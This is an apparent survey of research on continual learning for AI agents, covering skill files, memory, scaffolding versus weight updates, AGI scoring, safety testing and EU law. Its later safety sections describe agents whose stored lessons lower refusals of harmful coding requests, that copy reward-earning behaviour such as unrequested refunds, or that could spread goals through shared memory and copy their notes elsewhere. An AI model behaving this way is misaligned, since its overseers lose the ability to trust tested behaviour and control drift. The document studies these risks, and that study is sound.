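Adding a skill file can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise complete, even if the file covers the right subject. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 tasks from SkillsBench and a similar set of programming problems, changing only the skill file between runs. They blamed a file for a failure only if the agent passed the same task with no skill file or with a different one on a similar subject. Because results can differ between identical runs, they examined the evidence for 665 suspected cases and kept 307.

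The agent failed the task in 125 of these cases. In the other 182 it succeeded, but took more than twice as long or used more than twice as many tokens, most often because the file made it test its work excessively. Only two of the 125 failures came from a file that didn't suit the task at all. In 86, a relevant file led the agent to get a required part wrong, leave it out or run out of time. For example, one task required a program that let users set several options, including which language model to use. The example in the skill file left out the model setting, and the agent's program left it out too.

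These numbers don't show how often skill files do harm, because the team deliberately searched for harmful cases. In 87 of the 125 failures, the successful run also used a different skill file, so the comparison shows that one file was worse than another but doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded without one. But the results explain how skill files can help on average and still make an agent lose some of its abilities. Dong and colleagues point out that the human-written files in an earlier version of SkillsBench raised the average success rate while lowering it on 16 of 84 tasks.

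### Regression tests and rollback

Programmers have long had the same trouble with ordinary code, where fixing one fault often causes another. They use version control to record every change and regression tests to rerun things that used to work. If a change still does harm, they roll it back to the earlier version. The gate designed by Kang and colleagues automates much of this. Its saved cases are regression tests, and a rejected candidate needs no rollback because it never took effect. Unlike the gate, a person can read a new rule and realise that it contradicts an old one before any task fails.

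Regression tests detect only the losses they cover. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that engineers added to the coding agent's system prompt to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy. The line limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests showed no decline, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April 2026. Later, while investigating user complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. On one test, the word limit caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

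A fault in the code around the model took longer to find. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, the code cleared it again on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic didn't fix it until 10 April. In both cases, the bad edit was easy to undo but hard to identify. Anthropic has since said it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.

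Chance makes regression tests harder to interpret. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) cites an experiment on difficult tasks in which the median rate of switching between pass and fail was 13 percent, whether or not the scaffolding had changed. At that rate, about five of the coding agent's 40 tasks would switch between two identical runs, and perhaps half of the switches would look like losses. A strict gate that ran each task once would therefore reject many harmless edits. Running each task several times would help but take more compute.

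The same paper cites an experiment with GUARD, a system that checks edits before accepting them. The original scaffolding scored 65.81 percent on average across five subject areas. Accepting the best-looking edit every time lowered the score by almost ten points, to 56.11 percent, while GUARD raised it by less than one point, to 66.46 percent.

A system can also track each piece of advice separately, instead of accepting or rejecting a whole edit. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes KEEL, which splits skill files into separate claims and links each one to the test results that support it. A new claim is provisional until a later task confirms it. If good evidence contradicts a claim, KEEL hides the claim from the agent but keeps it on record. On 166 tasks arranged in related groups, KEEL raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 44.0 to 65.7 percent,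 but also raised the estimated cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the success rate from 37.3 to 28.9 percent, which suggests that tracking claims doesn't help much if the model misreads the evidence or can't use the advice.

### What survives a change of model

Differences between models matter for retention because developers often replace their models. The prompts and retrieval code discussed earlier, including Meta-Harness's, often helped models that weren't used to develop them. *HarnessNet* (2026) shows that a close relative of the old model doesn't necessarily benefit most. It used Qwen3.5-9B to build scaffolding for ALFWorld, then tested that scaffolding with two other models, both of which had failed most of the tasks without it. With the scaffolding, a Gemma model from a different family succeeded in 68.81 percent of the tasks, while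 a model fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only 49.54 percent.

How a system stores its experience also affects what survives. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, store the same 48 invented histories and answer questions from each other's memories. One format recorded facts in fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Changing which model had filled in the fields changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. With free-form notes, the other main format, switching to the other model's memory raised accuracy by 9.91 points for one model and lowered it by 13.28 for the other.

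Most of the errors with notes came from facts that the writing model left out. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 64.5 percent. Goyal and Ray then tried to repair the notes for the new model, aiming for at least 90 percent of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes. Rewriting the old notes never reached that target, but going back to the original histories did in 34 of 48 cases in one direction of transfer between the models. The models were small and the histories artificial, but the result supports the same conclusion as the puzzle experiments, that saving the original records is worthwhile.

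Some scaffolding survives a change of model but stops being useful. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that scaffolding contains assumptions about what a model can't do, which become outdated as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to rush to finish as its context filled up, which developers called "context anxiety". Anthropic found that summarising the earlier work didn't prevent this, so its scaffolding cleared the context and started a new agent with a written handover. A model without that tendency would need such handovers much less. Cognition also had to rework its coding agent, Devin, to suit Sonnet 4.5.

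By July 2026, Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt from about 800 tokens to 164 for its Claude 5 models and measured no decline on its internal coding tests, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (2026). Removing these instructions isn't forgetting if the new model does what they required without being told. The rule about generated files is different, because it states a fact about one project that no model can know in advance. A practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) likewise expected context management and fast checking to outlast the next model release, but expected superficial fixes for a model's weaknesses not to.

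A better model can also have trouble with scaffolding that worked before. The blog post *Better Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they called the editing tool in Pi, a coding agent. The edits were usually correct, but the tool rejected the calls. Older Claude models didn't do this with the same tool. Engineers who replace a model therefore need to rerun their regression tests even if they haven't changed the scaffolding. They also need to try removing old rules to find out which ones the new model still needs.

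## Scaffolding updates and weight updates tested side by side

Most experiments on continual learning compare one kind of scaffolding with another, or one training method with another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, released in July 2026, tested both approaches on the same sequences of tasks. Of its eight methods, two edit text and leave the weights unchanged, four retrain all the weights, and two fall in between.

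### One procedure for every kind of update

Each experiment is a series of stages, and each stage has its own training data and its own test. After every stage, an update procedure *U* can change any part of the system, including its weights, prompt or external memory, or leave everything as it was. If *S*(*k*) is the whole system after stage *k*, and *D*(*k*) is the training data for that stage, then

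*S*(*k*) = *U*(*S*(*k* − 1), *D*(*k*))

An engineer's edits would fit this definition too, but all the procedures in the experiments were automatic.

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt |
| ACE | A playbook of lessons in the prompt |
| SFT | All the weights, by training on correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights, while keeping the model close to its previous version |
| GRPO | All the weights, by rewarding the best of several attempts at each question |
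| SDPO | All the weights, by training the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
| Cartridges | A block of trained activations placed ahead of the input, with the weights fixed |
| In-place TTT | Some of the weights, adjusted for each input and then reset |

After each stage, the researchers test the system on every stage, including those it hasn't reached. *R*(*i*, *j*) is the score on test *j* after stage *i*, and *R*(0, *j*) is the score before any update. With *K* stages in total, backward transfer (BWT) measures what later stages did to earlier abilities:

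BWT = the average of *R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*) for *k* = 1 to *K* − 1

Forward transfer (FWT) measures whether earlier stages helped with a stage before the system trained on it:

FWT = the average of *R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*) for *k* = 2 to *K*

An invented system with three stages might produce these scores:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 40 | 30 | 50 |
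| After stage 1 | 60 | 36 | 50 |
| After stage 2 | 55 | 70 | 48 |
| After stage 3 | 50 | 40 | 65 |

The score on test 1 fell from 60 to 50 after stage 1, and the score on test 2 fell from 70 to 40 after stage 2, so backward transfer is (−10 − 30)/2 = −20. Stage 1 raised the score on test 2 by 6 before stage 2 began, and the first two stages lowered the score on test 3 by 2, so forward transfer is (6 − 2)/2 = 2.

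The system's average still rose from 40 at the start to about 52 at the end. A system that never changed would have a backward transfer of zero, which looks much better than −20. Both measures therefore need to be read alongside the scores.

### Results in four settings

The first experiment tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three unrelated subjects in sequence: calling software tools, answering questions about company finances (the FinQA benchmark) and answering biology questions. GEPA improved by almost 40 percent on FinQA during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern but was slightly more stable. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

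GEPA may have lost less financial skill than this suggests. An answer in the wrong format scored zero, and each subject required a different format. A prompt rewritten for biology could easily have made the model give its financial answers in the wrong format.

GEPA also had to use a single prompt for all three subjects, whereas an engineer would probably keep one for each and add code to choose between them. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on 12 rounds of code repairs, storing skills by type of task and retrieving only those of the matching type. Across 27 sequences in random order, this scored 0.055 higher on average than an agent that never updated its memory, and 0.063 higher than an agent that used one memory for everything. The single shared memory was therefore slightly worse than a memory that was never updated. But sorting tasks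 by type isn't always easy. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) studies mixed streams in which the system also has to work out which tasks belong together.

The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good update would teach the model the new facts without making it worse on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most, scoring 0.18 on changed facts after the first stage and 0.24 after the last, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, the most reliable method in the first experiment, did worse here, and its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the untrained model on changed facts, without a comparable loss on stable ones.

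These differences are less reliable than they look. The test had only 50 stable facts, so GEPA's loss amounts to about three of them. GEPA was also rewarded for its score on a validation set of changed facts, which may have inflated its result. Many of the "changed facts" differed only in formatting. When the researchers removed those and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer lost stable facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage of this revised test, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

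None of the eight methods could look anything up. For a fact that changes every few months, the obvious edit to the scaffolding is to add a search tool that finds the current page, but the experiment did not test this.

In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each stage covered one year from 2015 to 2020. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy on years it hadn't trained on rose to about 62 percent, while GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse at predicting later years. GEPA mostly added general advice about financial analysis to its prompt. But each year had only 50 test reports, so 62 percent in a single year would mean 31 correct predictions instead of 25.

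The last experiment was closest to the work of a deployed agent. The agent used web applications such as a copy of Gmail, and each step depended on earlier ones. For instance, it might create a label, rename it and apply it to an email. On three-step tasks, ACE raised the success rate of Qwen-32B, a larger model, from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. The agent had practised on 25 to 30 of these chains of steps and the team kept no separate test set, so some of the advice may have been specific to those chains.

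Fine-tuning helped here too. Qwen3-8B initially failed every chain longer than one step, but it completed 40.0 percent of the three-step chains after being trained on a stronger agent's successful attempts. This result can't be compared directly with ACE's because the models and the sources of instruction were different. Both methods raised success rates at every chain length, but the rates on ten-step chains remained low.

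*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most settings and that these settings call for "actual learning". Here "learning" means changes to weights, although the paper's definition of continual learning accepts any kind of update. The evidence supports a more limited claim that automatic prompt editing often fails to preserve or generalise what a small model has gained.

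The learner was Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, except in ACE's web test. A larger model might make better use of a long prompt. Outside the web tests, the four methods that retrained all the weights had only about 16 training steps per stage, so more training might have produced larger gains or more forgetting. For the coding agent, the most important limitation is that no person read a failed attempt and decided what to change. An engineer who saw the biology prompt making financial answers worse could have fixed it in a few minutes.

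### Comparing an agent with a copy that forgets

An agent's score can rise without any learning if the later tasks are easier. An agent can also solve 95 percent of its tasks without getting any better at them, as Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*. The usual remedy is to run an identical copy of the agent on the same tasks and wipe the copy's memory before each one. Any consistent difference between their scores then comes from what the first agent has kept from earlier tasks.

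*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, and scores higher for using fewer queries. An agent that remembers what the columns mean can answer later questions faster. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent also has to discard what is no longer true.

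If *r* is the average score with memory, *r*₀ the average score of the wiped copy, and *r*_max the highest possible average, the normalised gain is

(*r* − *r*₀) / (*r*_max − *r*₀)

If the wiped copy averages 0.40 and the agent with memory averages 0.55, out of a maximum of 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent of the available improvement. An agent that scores 0.90 both with and without its memory has a gain of zero.

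A benchmark leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, includes five kinds of scaffolding around the same model, GPT-5.4:

| Scaffolding around GPT-5.4 | Gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 22.4 | $18.34 |
| Full history kept in the context | 18.9 | $18.39 |
| Notes that the model writes for itself | 15.6 | $14.28 |
| Codex | 12.0 | $27.21 |
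| ACE | 7.7 | $62.75 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the highest gain on the leaderboard, 24.1 percent, both with its full history in the context and inside Claude Code. Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the history in the context works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly show this for ACE, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did about as well as keeping the history, and the margins of error were too wide to rank the two.

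Keeping everything in context also suits the benchmark because its sequences have only 12 to 120 tasks. A year of office work wouldn't fit. The benchmark allows systems that change their weights, but Asawa and colleagues didn't test any.

They also divided the gain into two parts. The gain on the first task after a change in conditions measures stability, because the agent has only older experience to draw on. The gain on the following tasks measures plasticity, because the agent can now learn from the new conditions. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability. Most of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and they lost much of it when those conditions changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes was the most stable but adapted less well to new information.

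The choice of tasks can also hide learning. If nothing in the first task is useful in the second, an agent with an excellent memory will do no better than its wiped copy. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares ordinary task sequences with ones designed so that later tasks reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. The sequences designed for reuse separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which barely distinguished them. Memory often produced only small gains on ordinary sequences and new tasks, and it sometimes made agents worse.

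### Results from newer models

The models on the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard are several releases old, and newer ones seem to use memory better. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how the company's models decide what to save before they know what they will need. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 on the benchmark's database task with memory and 0.655 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 and 0.644. If the highest possible score is 1, memory closed a little over half of the gap between each model's score without memory and the maximum. These results cover only one of the benchmark's six tasks and come from the company that sells the models.

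The research also included tests of what Anthropic calls "dreaming", in which a model reviews its session records between sessions and corrects and organises its notes. The model does this editing itself, and its weights stay the same. In one game of Pokémon, the agent had recorded the wrong location for a building and kept getting lost. After dreaming corrected the note, the agent reached the next town, while in a run with the uncorrected note it kept going back and forth. In a test with about 350,000 company documents and 25 questions, the system answered 13 percent of the questions to the required standard when dreaming covered two sessions, and 48 percent when it covered 128.

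Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning with an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised. An agent plays ten games, taking notes, and its result is the better of its last two. The baseline is a second run of only two games, in which the agent has to score as well as it can immediately, rather than a run with its memory wiped. The difference estimates how much eight practice games improve the agent's score.

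In its early experiments, Epoch AI saw very little evidence that models improved with practice. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives after ten games than after two, and other leading models gained two or three. Independent auditors had argued in July that the benchmark's set-up might understate what models can learn, partly because agents failed to correct contradictions in their notes. Epoch AI chose not to make agents reorganise their notes, because it considers doing so part of the ability it wants to measure. The improvement since the early experiments came with new models, so better weights seem to have made the same kind of scaffolding more useful.

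### Notes and weights with the same teacher

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares memory with weight changes more directly. An agent gets 200 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC, each with a hidden rule. There are 25 rules, and each comes up eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the agent can't succeed by remembering old answers.

The agent uses one point for each wrong answer and each worked example it requests. If it fails to solve a puzzle, it uses 16 points, the maximum. An agent that has learned a rule can solve the next puzzle of that kind without using any points.

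Afterwards the researchers stop all updates and give the agent two tests, one with new puzzles that follow the familiar rules and one with rules it has never met. On each test, they calculate the share of the wiped copy's cost that the agent avoids:

*S* = (cost of the wiped copy − cost of the agent) / cost of the wiped copy

If the wiped copy spends an average of eight points per puzzle and the agent spends two, *S* is 0.75. During the 200 puzzles themselves, even an agent with perfect memory has to spend points learning each rule the first time, so the researchers instead divide the saving by the most that a perfect memory could have saved.

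These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with each method measured against its own wiped or untrained copy:

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules (%) | Saving on new rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| The examples it had paid for | 37 | −1 |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert guidance | 34 | None measurable |
| A program for each rule | 65 | 3 |
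| Changes to its weights, taught by the stronger model | 57 | 29 |

GLM-5.3 Flash was the teacher for both the notes in the third row and the weight changes in the last row, so the comparison is fairer than most. Code that stored a program for each rule did at least as well as training on familiar rules, but only training helped with new ones. Each stored program solves one kind of puzzle, while training seems to have made the model better at working out rules in general.

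Some of that benefit came from learning to use the scaffolding. The untrained model solved 18 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles inside the full scaffolding but 31 in a simple program without coding tools, so the tools were hurting its performance. After training, it solved between 47 and 52 inside the full scaffolding. The training needed a stronger model to demonstrate good moves. Methods without such a teacher, including reinforcement learning, didn't work in these experiments.

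The scaffolding did badly at first partly because it often didn't show the model the notes it needed. When GLM-5.3 Flash was the learner, it wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the software showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before receiving the next puzzle. The model saw the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. Lenton and colleagues also report that some of this scaffolding's built-in skills failed to load in their runs, so the first results may understate how well it works. They work for a company that builds agent systems, though not the ones they tested.

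The researchers then added "expert guidance", which instructed the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples and store it for reuse. With this guidance, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74 percent on familiar rules, compared with 25 percent from its own notes. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, saved between 62 and 72 percent in three kinds of scaffolding. People wrote this guidance to correct what they had seen the agents fail to do, much as the engineer did with the rule about generated files. The guidance covered how to learn but left the agents to find each rule, and it produced no measurable saving on new rules.

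Weight changes can also make existing notes more useful. Engram, a company that sells such systems, reported in November 2026 that training a model to use a fixed set of notes raised its scores by 7 to 20 points. The gain came from weight changes that made the model better at using its scaffolding. This fits the other evidence that agents often have good notes but fail to use them. It also suggests that the choice between scaffolding and weights matters less than how well they work together.

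### What a direct test of human edits would require

None of these experiments measures how much a system gains when engineers keep editing its scaffolding. A benchmark that wipes an agent's memory usually leaves its system prompt and tools in place. If an engineer has already improved them, the copies with and without memory both benefit, so the difference between their scores doesn't include that improvement. To measure the effect of human edits, an experiment would have to compare the current system with one that uses the scaffolding from before the first edit.

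A direct test would give one fixed model a long series of tasks, with some problems returning and new ones appearing. After each batch, engineers would read the traces and edit the scaffolding, but they would never see the final test. To find out whether the agent's experience mattered, a second group would improve the same scaffolding without seeing any traces. Suppose the original agent solves 28 of 40 new tasks, the second group's version solves 32, and the version from the engineers who read the traces solves 36. Four of the eight additional successes would then come from general engineering knowledge, and the other four from the agent's recorded failures.

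Two more versions would allow a comparison with automatic methods. In one, the agent would edit its own scaffolding after reading the same traces, and in the other, researchers would train its weights on them. Every version would need to repeat some early tasks at the end, to reveal forgetting, and attempt some unfamiliar ones. The researchers would need to record working hours as well as computing costs, because ten engineers could probably improve almost any agent given enough time.

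The people are the hardest part to control. An engineer who has read the traces can't forget them before joining the other group, so each group needs different people, and enough of them to average out differences in skill. Epoch AI faced a similar problem when it tested human players. It couldn't have the same person start over with less practice, so it compared each player's last two games with their first two.

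No published experiment appears to have done all this. Continual-ARC comes closest, but its researchers wrote the expert guidance themselves, didn't keep revising it as tasks arrived, and had no second group working without the traces. SkillsBench's skill writers didn't draw on the agents' failures, and LangChain's engineers tested their edits on the same tasks they had studied. Good evidence shows that people can improve a fixed model's performance by editing its scaffolding, but nobody has measured how long the improvements keep coming or how they compare with training the model on the same experience.

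## What the classification changes for AGI criteria, safety testing and law

Anyone who defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), tests AI systems for safety or regulates them has to decide which changes count as learning. These groups use different definitions, so the same edit to a rule file can matter a great deal for one purpose and hardly at all for another.

### Memory in a definition of AGI

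*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten components, each worth up to 10 percent of the total score. The components come from a theory of human intelligence based on a century of test results. One of them is long-term memory storage, which the paper describes as the capability to continually learn new information.

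Associative memory is worth 4 of the component's 10 points and includes applying a user's earlier corrections without a reminder. Remembering the gist of stories and events is worth 3, and exact recall is worth the other 3. One sample request is to format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a total score of 27 percent and GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the only component in which GPT-5 scored nothing. Chat products could already save notes between sessions by then, but Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure underlying abilities, and they worry that a system can pass general tests through "compensatory strategies", which they call "capability contortions". A very long context or a program that retrieves stored documents can stand in for long-term memory, but in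 their view both hide the fact that the ability is missing.

The blog post *Continual Learning* agrees, and points out that information is lost once a large code repository overflows the context. Its other example, a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week, is less convincing because a dated list in a file would solve the problem.

The sample requests don't rule out files either. A coding agent that loads AGENTS.md can apply last week's correction without a reminder, and a text file is well suited to exact recall. A tester who judged only the answers would probably give such an agent more than zero. The tests are therefore functional, but the zero score seems to depend on a further, mechanistic condition that the memory must be part of the AI's own cognitive machinery. Who writes the file also matters, because the component covers acquiring information as well as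 storing it, and an agent that applies a line typed by an engineer has shown only that it can use a lesson.

The 2025 scores seem to be the latest, since *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses them. The zeros are therefore for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer agents that organise their own notes might score higher if the tester allowed notes.

How much that decision matters depends on how the ten scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weighting and asks whether a system that retains nothing new across sessions can be called generally intelligent. A system that scores zero on memory and 100 percent on everything else gets 90 percent under a simple average. *Continual Learning* mentions a proposal to use a different family of averages, which includes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores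 multiplied together). The same system's geometric mean is zero. Counting notes as memory could therefore raise its score by ten points under the simple average and by a hundred under the geometric mean.

### Whether only performance matters

One could object that only the system's performance matters, since an employer pays for finished work and has little reason to care whether an assistant remembers through its weights or through files. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this objection because they present their score as a measure of human-like cognitive abilities, not as a direct predictor of automation. An AI system could therefore do many office jobs and still fall short of AGI as they define it.

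*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a post in the LessWrong sequence on continual learning, cites a Twitter poll about the first AI system able to step straight into a knowledge worker's job. Most respondents expected it to learn through a collection of text files and retrieval. A Twitter poll is weak evidence, but the expectation is reasonable for jobs that mostly combine familiar skills with facts about a particular workplace.

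The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended continual learning is impossible without changing the weights. By "open-ended" he means what humanity has done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them. A model with fixed weights would have to get centuries of unfamiliar ideas from its context alone. But *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* points out that a knowledge worker doesn't need to learn in that sense.

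Performance doesn't settle the matter in favour of scaffolding, because results depend on how long and varied the test is. If notes only hide a missing ability, a long enough job should expose the gap, for example when the agent has to build one new idea on another. Continual-ARC found that only training helped much with new rules, which is a difference of this kind. If an agent worked for years in changing conditions without such failures, it would be hard to say what practical ability it lacked.

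### How long a safety test stays valid

Safety testers need to know whether the system people use still behaves like the one they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights as people use it. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. Users then push back on its refusals, often truthfully explaining that they are security professionals. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it refuses less and less, and after six months the test results no longer describe the model in use.

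The article restricts continual learning to changes in a model's weights. It excludes memory and retrieval because someone can delete a harmful document, while nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to treat stored documents and weights differently when something goes wrong, but it doesn't mean test results stay valid as long as the weights are fixed.

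Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a large change in safety without any change in weights. A coding agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The team then gave it harmful programming requests, with and without those strategies in its context. The strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. (In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor did the harm successfully.)

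The result comes from one model. Because the comparison was with an empty memory, it doesn't show whether the lessons themselves caused the damage or whether any long passage of coding advice would have done the same. Either way, a safety test of the model alone would have missed the damage.

The team also gave agents invented records of past cases and the feedback on them. Some agents copied whatever had earned good feedback, even when it no longer served anyone. A customer-service agent, for example, might offer refunds nobody had requested. Changing the weights was no safer, since models trained on data they had generated themselves also became less safe.

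*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) concludes that a trustworthy agent needs a new evaluation when its skill, memory or configuration files change. *OpenART* (2026), a large set of safety tests for agents, also found that agents' safety depended on how developers had built them as well as on the model.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, express the problem formally. A system's response to an input *x* is drawn from the probabilities

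*p*(· | *z*, *x*)

where *z* is the system's current state, including its memories and weights. If *z* never changes, a test before release also covers later use. If *z* changes with experience, the test covers only the starting state, and copies of the system drift apart as they serve different users.

They count learning within a context, through stored files and skills, and through changes to the system's parameters. But they exclude one-off fine-tuning by users and new releases by developers, because these aren't continuous and autonomous. An engineer's edit to AGENTS.md seems to fall outside their definition for the same reason, although it can change *z* just as much as a note the agent writes.

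The exclusion makes some sense for testing. A deliberate edit happens at a known moment, so the team can rerun its safety tests before committing it, as it would regression tests. The team has no such moment when an agent writes notes after every task for thousands of customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a system after every change when it adapts often and differently for each user. They propose running systems through long simulated histories before release to see what they can become, and training monitors to forecast how they will change. They accept that this may fail if small differences in experience grow into large differences in behaviour.

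### Reading and undoing a change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, another post in the LessWrong sequence, describes a "last-mover advantage" that safety measures have had until now. Developers can make safety training and testing the last steps before release, and nothing changes the model afterwards. Continual learning removes that advantage. An agent might pick up bad habits from a job that rewards them, revise its goals after reflecting on them, or pass its goals on to other agents through a shared memory.

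According to the post, all these risks are much more severe when people can't read the updates and nothing limits how far the agent can drift from the version that testers examined. Text updates are usually easier to read, and the drift they cause is usually easier to limit. A monitor can read an agent's notes alongside its reasoning, and a filter can check what the agent has kept as well as what it was shown. People can also delete one bad note and leave the rest, whereas rolling back weights loses the good changes too. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, removing the strategies from the context would restore the original refusal rate.

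However, a reviewer who can read a note can't necessarily predict its effect. A reviewer might well have approved those coding strategies, since they came from ordinary programming work. The GEPA prompt that ruined GPT-5 Mini's performance in mathematics was also readable. Deleting a note also can't undo what the agent has already done because of it.

Storing what an agent learns as text is more dangerous than storing it in weights in one respect. If everything the agent has learned is in a few files, it can copy them to start similar agents elsewhere without stealing a model's weights. The post treats this as a serious risk, but a smaller one than shared memories that nobody can read.

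*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favors future agents that resemble Claude Code, whose plain-language memories people can edit freely. It concedes that one prompt probably can't hold every useful strategy and that automatic prompt editing doesn't match reinforcement learning on weights. It therefore suggests using text for the updates that matter most for safety, and weight changes where they improve performance. Competition could undermine this plan, because companies may accept unreadable updates if they make agents much better at the work.

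### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains rules for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The Act is in force, but according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, its high-risk rules don't apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would probably not be high-risk, so an agent that ranks job applicants is a better example.

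A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment's documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

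That description doesn't mention weights. Read literally, it covers an applicant-ranking agent that writes its own notes and changes its rankings because of them. It doesn't seem to cover an engineer's edit, because that isn't automatic. The Commission may read the wording differently.

Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. If the agent saves its past rankings and loads them as examples when it assesses new applicants, an early bias against people with career breaks would repeatedly enter its context. Stored notes fit the Article's wording at least as well as weight changes do, though this too is an interpretation.

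An engineer's edits come under the general rule on substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper, explains that a change is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The paper proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including added tools, agent scaffolding and system prompts that unlock new capabilities.

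The list is a proposal, not law. The paper argues that routine updates should generally not require a new assessment, and it appeared in a series that companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to. When it came out in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. The verdicts in the table are interpretations of how the general rule applies to the applicant-ranking agent.

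| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| An engineer corrects a date format in the prompt | Routine maintenance |
| An engineer adds a rule that penalises career breaks | Substantial if unforeseen and if it affects compliance, for example by adding bias |
| An engineer adds a tool that assesses applicants' videos | Probably substantial unless the original assessment covered it |
| The agent saves notes within limits set in the original assessment | Not substantial |
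| The agent's notes take its behaviour beyond those limits | Substantial if this affects compliance |
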